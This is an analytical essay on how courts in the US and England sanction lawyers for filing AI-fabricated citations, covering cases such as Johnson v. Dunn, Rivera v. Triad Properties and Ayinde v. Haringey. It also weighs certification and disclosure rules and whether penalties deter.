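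In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Manasco describes how fabricated citations got into two motions. William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his two supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. Cranford corrected the grammar and filed the motions. He said he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, who led the group, let Cranford put Lunsford's name on both motions, assuming someone else had checked the citations.

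Manasco then found that the usual rules did not cover what the lawyers had done. Rule 11 excludes motions about the exchange of evidence because its drafters expected other rules to cover misconduct in them, but those rules do not address false statements of law. Alabama's duty of candour covers only statements a lawyer knows to be false. She could therefore rely only on her inherent power to sanction them, which required conduct equivalent to bad faith.

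Manasco found it in all three men. Reeves had ignored his firm's warnings and its rule that lawyers get written permission to use AI. Cranford and Lunsford had not known that AI was used, but neither had tried to confirm what the motions said. Three hours after Manasco ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, Lunsford made matters worse by asking to miss the hearing.

Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points, so the motions had not misled anyone about the law. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction. A lighter sanction would have encouraged lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use a chatbot to fill in the citations. She also gave no credit for embarrassing press coverage, unlike Castel, who counted publicity in the lawyers' favour in *Mata*.

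Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar. They had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at the firm. She wrote that if fines worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite", so she did not fine them.

This argument is weak because a long list of sanctioned lawyers shows only that fines did not deter everyone. Any lawyers who began checking because of the fines would not be on the list. Reeves's conduct is better evidence for her view. He didn't look up five citations, even though he knew the firm's policy, had access to a commercial database and worked in a profession that had been reading about *Mata* for two years.

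### Rivera v. Triad Properties

Manasco went further eight months later, in a case where Joshua Watkins represented Joel Rivera and a supermarket business against two groups of companies and their staff, the Triad and Fite defendants. Shortly before midnight on 2 May 2025, Watkins twice filed a copy of Triad's own motion instead of his response to it. A few minutes later he filed a response containing false citations. At 4:28 a.m. he emailed the judge's office a "correct" version that no longer contained several of them.

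When the defendants' lawyers reported the false citations, Watkins accused them of "linguistic gymnastics". He admitted using AI but assured the court that a lawyer had verified every citation. He later asked permission to correct his answer but attached the wrong brief. When Manasco questioned him about this at a hearing, he blamed court staff.

In *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), also from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Manasco suspended Watkins from her district's courts for three months and removed him and his former firm, Burrill Watkins, from the case. The firm had to pay $11,453 to the Triad defendants and shared liability with Watkins for $35,603.90 to the Fite defendants, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

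Three quarters of the money therefore went to the Fite side, even though the brief filed against it contained no invented cases. After hearing about the fakes in the other brief, the Fite lawyers had to check every citation in the one filed against them, and they found that Watkins had overstated real cases. Manasco wanted the award to cover this work so that the misconduct would be unprofitable. She called fines paid to the court "relatively ineffective" by comparison.

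The firm, Burrill Watkins, argued that it had not known what Watkins was doing. But Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Manasco held that ignorance is not an exceptional circumstance. If it were, firms would benefit from not supervising their lawyers. Burrill Watkins had paid for AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it, apparently without any controls.

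Manasco had released Butler Snow without a sanction. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023, and after the motions came to light it paid for an outside investigation of every filing the lawyers involved had made in Alabama's federal courts over two years. The comparison seems to show that careful firms are treated better, but the legal basis was different too. Because Rule 11 did not apply in *Johnson*, Manasco needed evidence that the firm itself had acted in something like bad faith. Under Rule 11, the firm would have been liable by default and would have had to argue that its precautions were exceptional.

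Judges elsewhere in Alabama have also spared firms from sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that a judge publicly reprimanded Cassie Preston, who had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on unsupported arguments, but did not sanction the firm, Gordon Rees.

### Ayinde v. Haringey

English courts can make lawyers pay without finding bad faith. Frederick Ayinde challenged a decision by the London borough of Haringey, and the papers his lawyers filed cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025) reports in *The insider* that many people suspected AI, but nobody established where the citations came from. Mosby notes in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that the barrister could not explain them to the court's satisfaction.

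Ritchie (2025) heard *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* on 3 April 2025. One issue was whether to make a wasted costs order (ICLR, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council*, 2025). Such an order makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Because negligence is enough, Ritchie could order the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay without deciding whether either had used a chatbot.

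A more senior court then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt, which can lead to prison. A hearing on 23 May focused on this question, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), from the law centre's own solicitors. On 6 June the court decided this case and a second one about false citations in a single judgment, High Court of Justice's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). The judges found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but referred her to the barristers' regulator instead.

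### Would a special rule help?

The judges in *Park* thought that lawyers don't need an AI rule to know that their filings must be accurate. Many other courts have introduced such rules anyway, usually in one of three forms.

In May 2025 the federal court for southern Texas issued a standing order for all its cases, cautioning lawyers and self-represented litigants not to use AI without checking its output. The order was a reminder and added no new duty. Two months later one of the court's judges, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. She complained that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding fake citations.

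Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. This could help a judge decide which briefs to check first, but only if the signer knows whether AI was used. Cranford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so he could have signed an honest statement that the motions contained no AI-generated material. Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI spreads into research databases and word processors, because nearly every brief will carry the same statement.

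Certification rules require filers to say that they have checked the citations. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Since December 2024, lawyers who file written arguments in Ontario's civil courts have had to certify that they are satisfied that every authority listed is authentic. Both rules address whether someone checked the citations, which is more useful for a judge to know than whether someone used AI.

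Critics of certificate rules can fairly say that a lawyer's signature already certifies under Rule 11 that the citations were checked. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may also sign a certificate without checking the citations, and Watkins claimed in writing to have verified citations that were false. Recorded cases across Canada still rose in 2025 despite the Ontario rule, although those figures include other provinces and people without lawyers.

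*Johnson* is the best argument for a new rule, because the existing rules did not cover the two motions. A certification rule for every filing would have covered them, and Manasco would not have had to look for another legal basis. The rule would also show self-represented litigants, few of whom have read Rule 11, what they must do.

A certificate would be harder to sign carelessly if it named the person who opened each case and the database they used. Butler Snow promised a similar check within the firm. Before any filing, someone must now confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Junior lawyers must also check what they sign even when a senior lawyer sent it to them, which directly addresses how the fakes got past Cranford.

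### Do penalties deter?

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of American cases involving lawyers recorded each year in Charlotin's database rose more than twentyfold, while sanctions grew from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues treat the growth in cases as evidence that sanctions have not made lawyers careful, as had been hoped.

Rising case numbers are weak evidence that sanctions don't make lawyers check, because cases might have risen even faster without sanctions. Judges may also have raised penalties because they were seeing more cases. And fee awards can increase the number of recorded cases even if they deter some lawyers. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for their fees, which gives them a reason to look for fakes they would once have ignored.

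The fall in recorded cases later in 2026 is no easier to interpret than the rise. Anyone who attributes the rise to sanctions would have to attribute the fall to them too.

Repeat offenders show more clearly that a penalty failed, at least for one person. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a recent example involving LiveVideo, the plaintiff in a federal lawsuit in New York. In August 2025 a magistrate judge noticed a leftover line in one of LiveVideo's filings that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The next month the court imposed a $10,000 penalty on LiveVideo and its lawyer, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings.

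LiveVideo then filed a series of motions in violation of that order, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. Even its brief opposing further sanctions, filed in April 2026, contained hallucinated citations. In June the court awarded the defendants $85,056. The lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions, so threatening him with sanctions could do little to improve it.

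Feldman in *Flycatcher* and Lindsay in *Jimenez-Fogarty* also filed false citations after a judge had challenged earlier ones. But nobody seems to have counted how many sanctioned lawyers reoffend. If there were three or four repeat offenders among several hundred lawyers, sanctions could still be working on almost everyone else.

The Alabama cases are another weak test. About eight months after *Johnson*, a lawyer named Edward May fabricated quotations in a filing in the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, according to *State National Insurance Company, Inc. v. Treadwell* (2026). Manasco's order did not deter everyone. *Rivera* should not count against the order, because Watkins filed his false citations before Manasco issued it.

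Researchers could test whether the new rules work by comparing courts that have them with similar courts that don't. None of the studies of court filings described so far does this. Researchers would need random audits like the one described earlier rather than counts of recorded cases, because a court with an AI order may look harder for violations. Ideally, the audits would cover filings from before and after a rule such as Florida's, and from a neighbouring state over the same period. Courts with the worst problems may be the first to adopt rules, so a comparison at a single moment could make a useful rule look harmful.

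If 1% of filings contained a fabricated citation and a court rule halved that rate, researchers would need to compare about 4,700 filings made under the rule with about 4,700 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Harsher penalties or more checking?

Many judges think lighter sanctions have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana that called them "insufficient to deter the conduct". Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

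A penalty deters lawyers less when they don't expect to be caught. In the earlier example, looking up 40 citations cost a lawyer about $380, 39% of unchecked briefs contained a fabrication, and courts caught one in ten of those. On these figures, the penalty would have to reach about $9,700 before the lookup saved the lawyer money. If courts caught half of the faulty briefs, about $1,950 would be enough. Courts could therefore create the same incentive with modest fines by running every brief through a citation lookup as it arrives. Neither larger fines nor better detection would have much effect on a lawyer who feels certain that the citations are real.

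Severe sanctions also take a lot of work to impose. Courts in Manasco's circuit must be more careful as a penalty gets closer to suspension, and look for knowing or reckless misconduct. Her order in *Rivera* runs to 162 pages. A judge may choose a short warning over writing an order like that, which could be one reason penalties are so uneven.

Sanctions are uneven partly because judges deliberately punish lies more heavily than mistakes. Wilkins admitted what had happened in *Brooks* and paid $1,000, while Feldman did not admit what had happened in his case and paid nearly 40 times as much. But sanctions do not always match blame. Reeves, who had used ChatGPT, received the same sanction as the two colleagues who had not known about it.

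Sanctions can also hurt clients. Removing Dunn's lawyers caused him little trouble, because the state's Attorney General had other lawyers ready to take over. The owners of the supermarket in *Rivera* lost their whole law firm, although Manasco counted them among the victims of what Watkins had done. She accepted that harm to protect the case from further trouble. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost the case.

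Most of the people in Charlotin's American entries have no lawyer, and courts cannot suspend them from practice, refer them to the bar or remove them from their own lawsuits. Courts can fine them, but Liu and colleagues warn that rising sanctions may lead these litigants to stop using AI, even when it helps them present a valid claim. They recommend that courts add instructions on checking AI-generated citations to their guides for people without lawyers.
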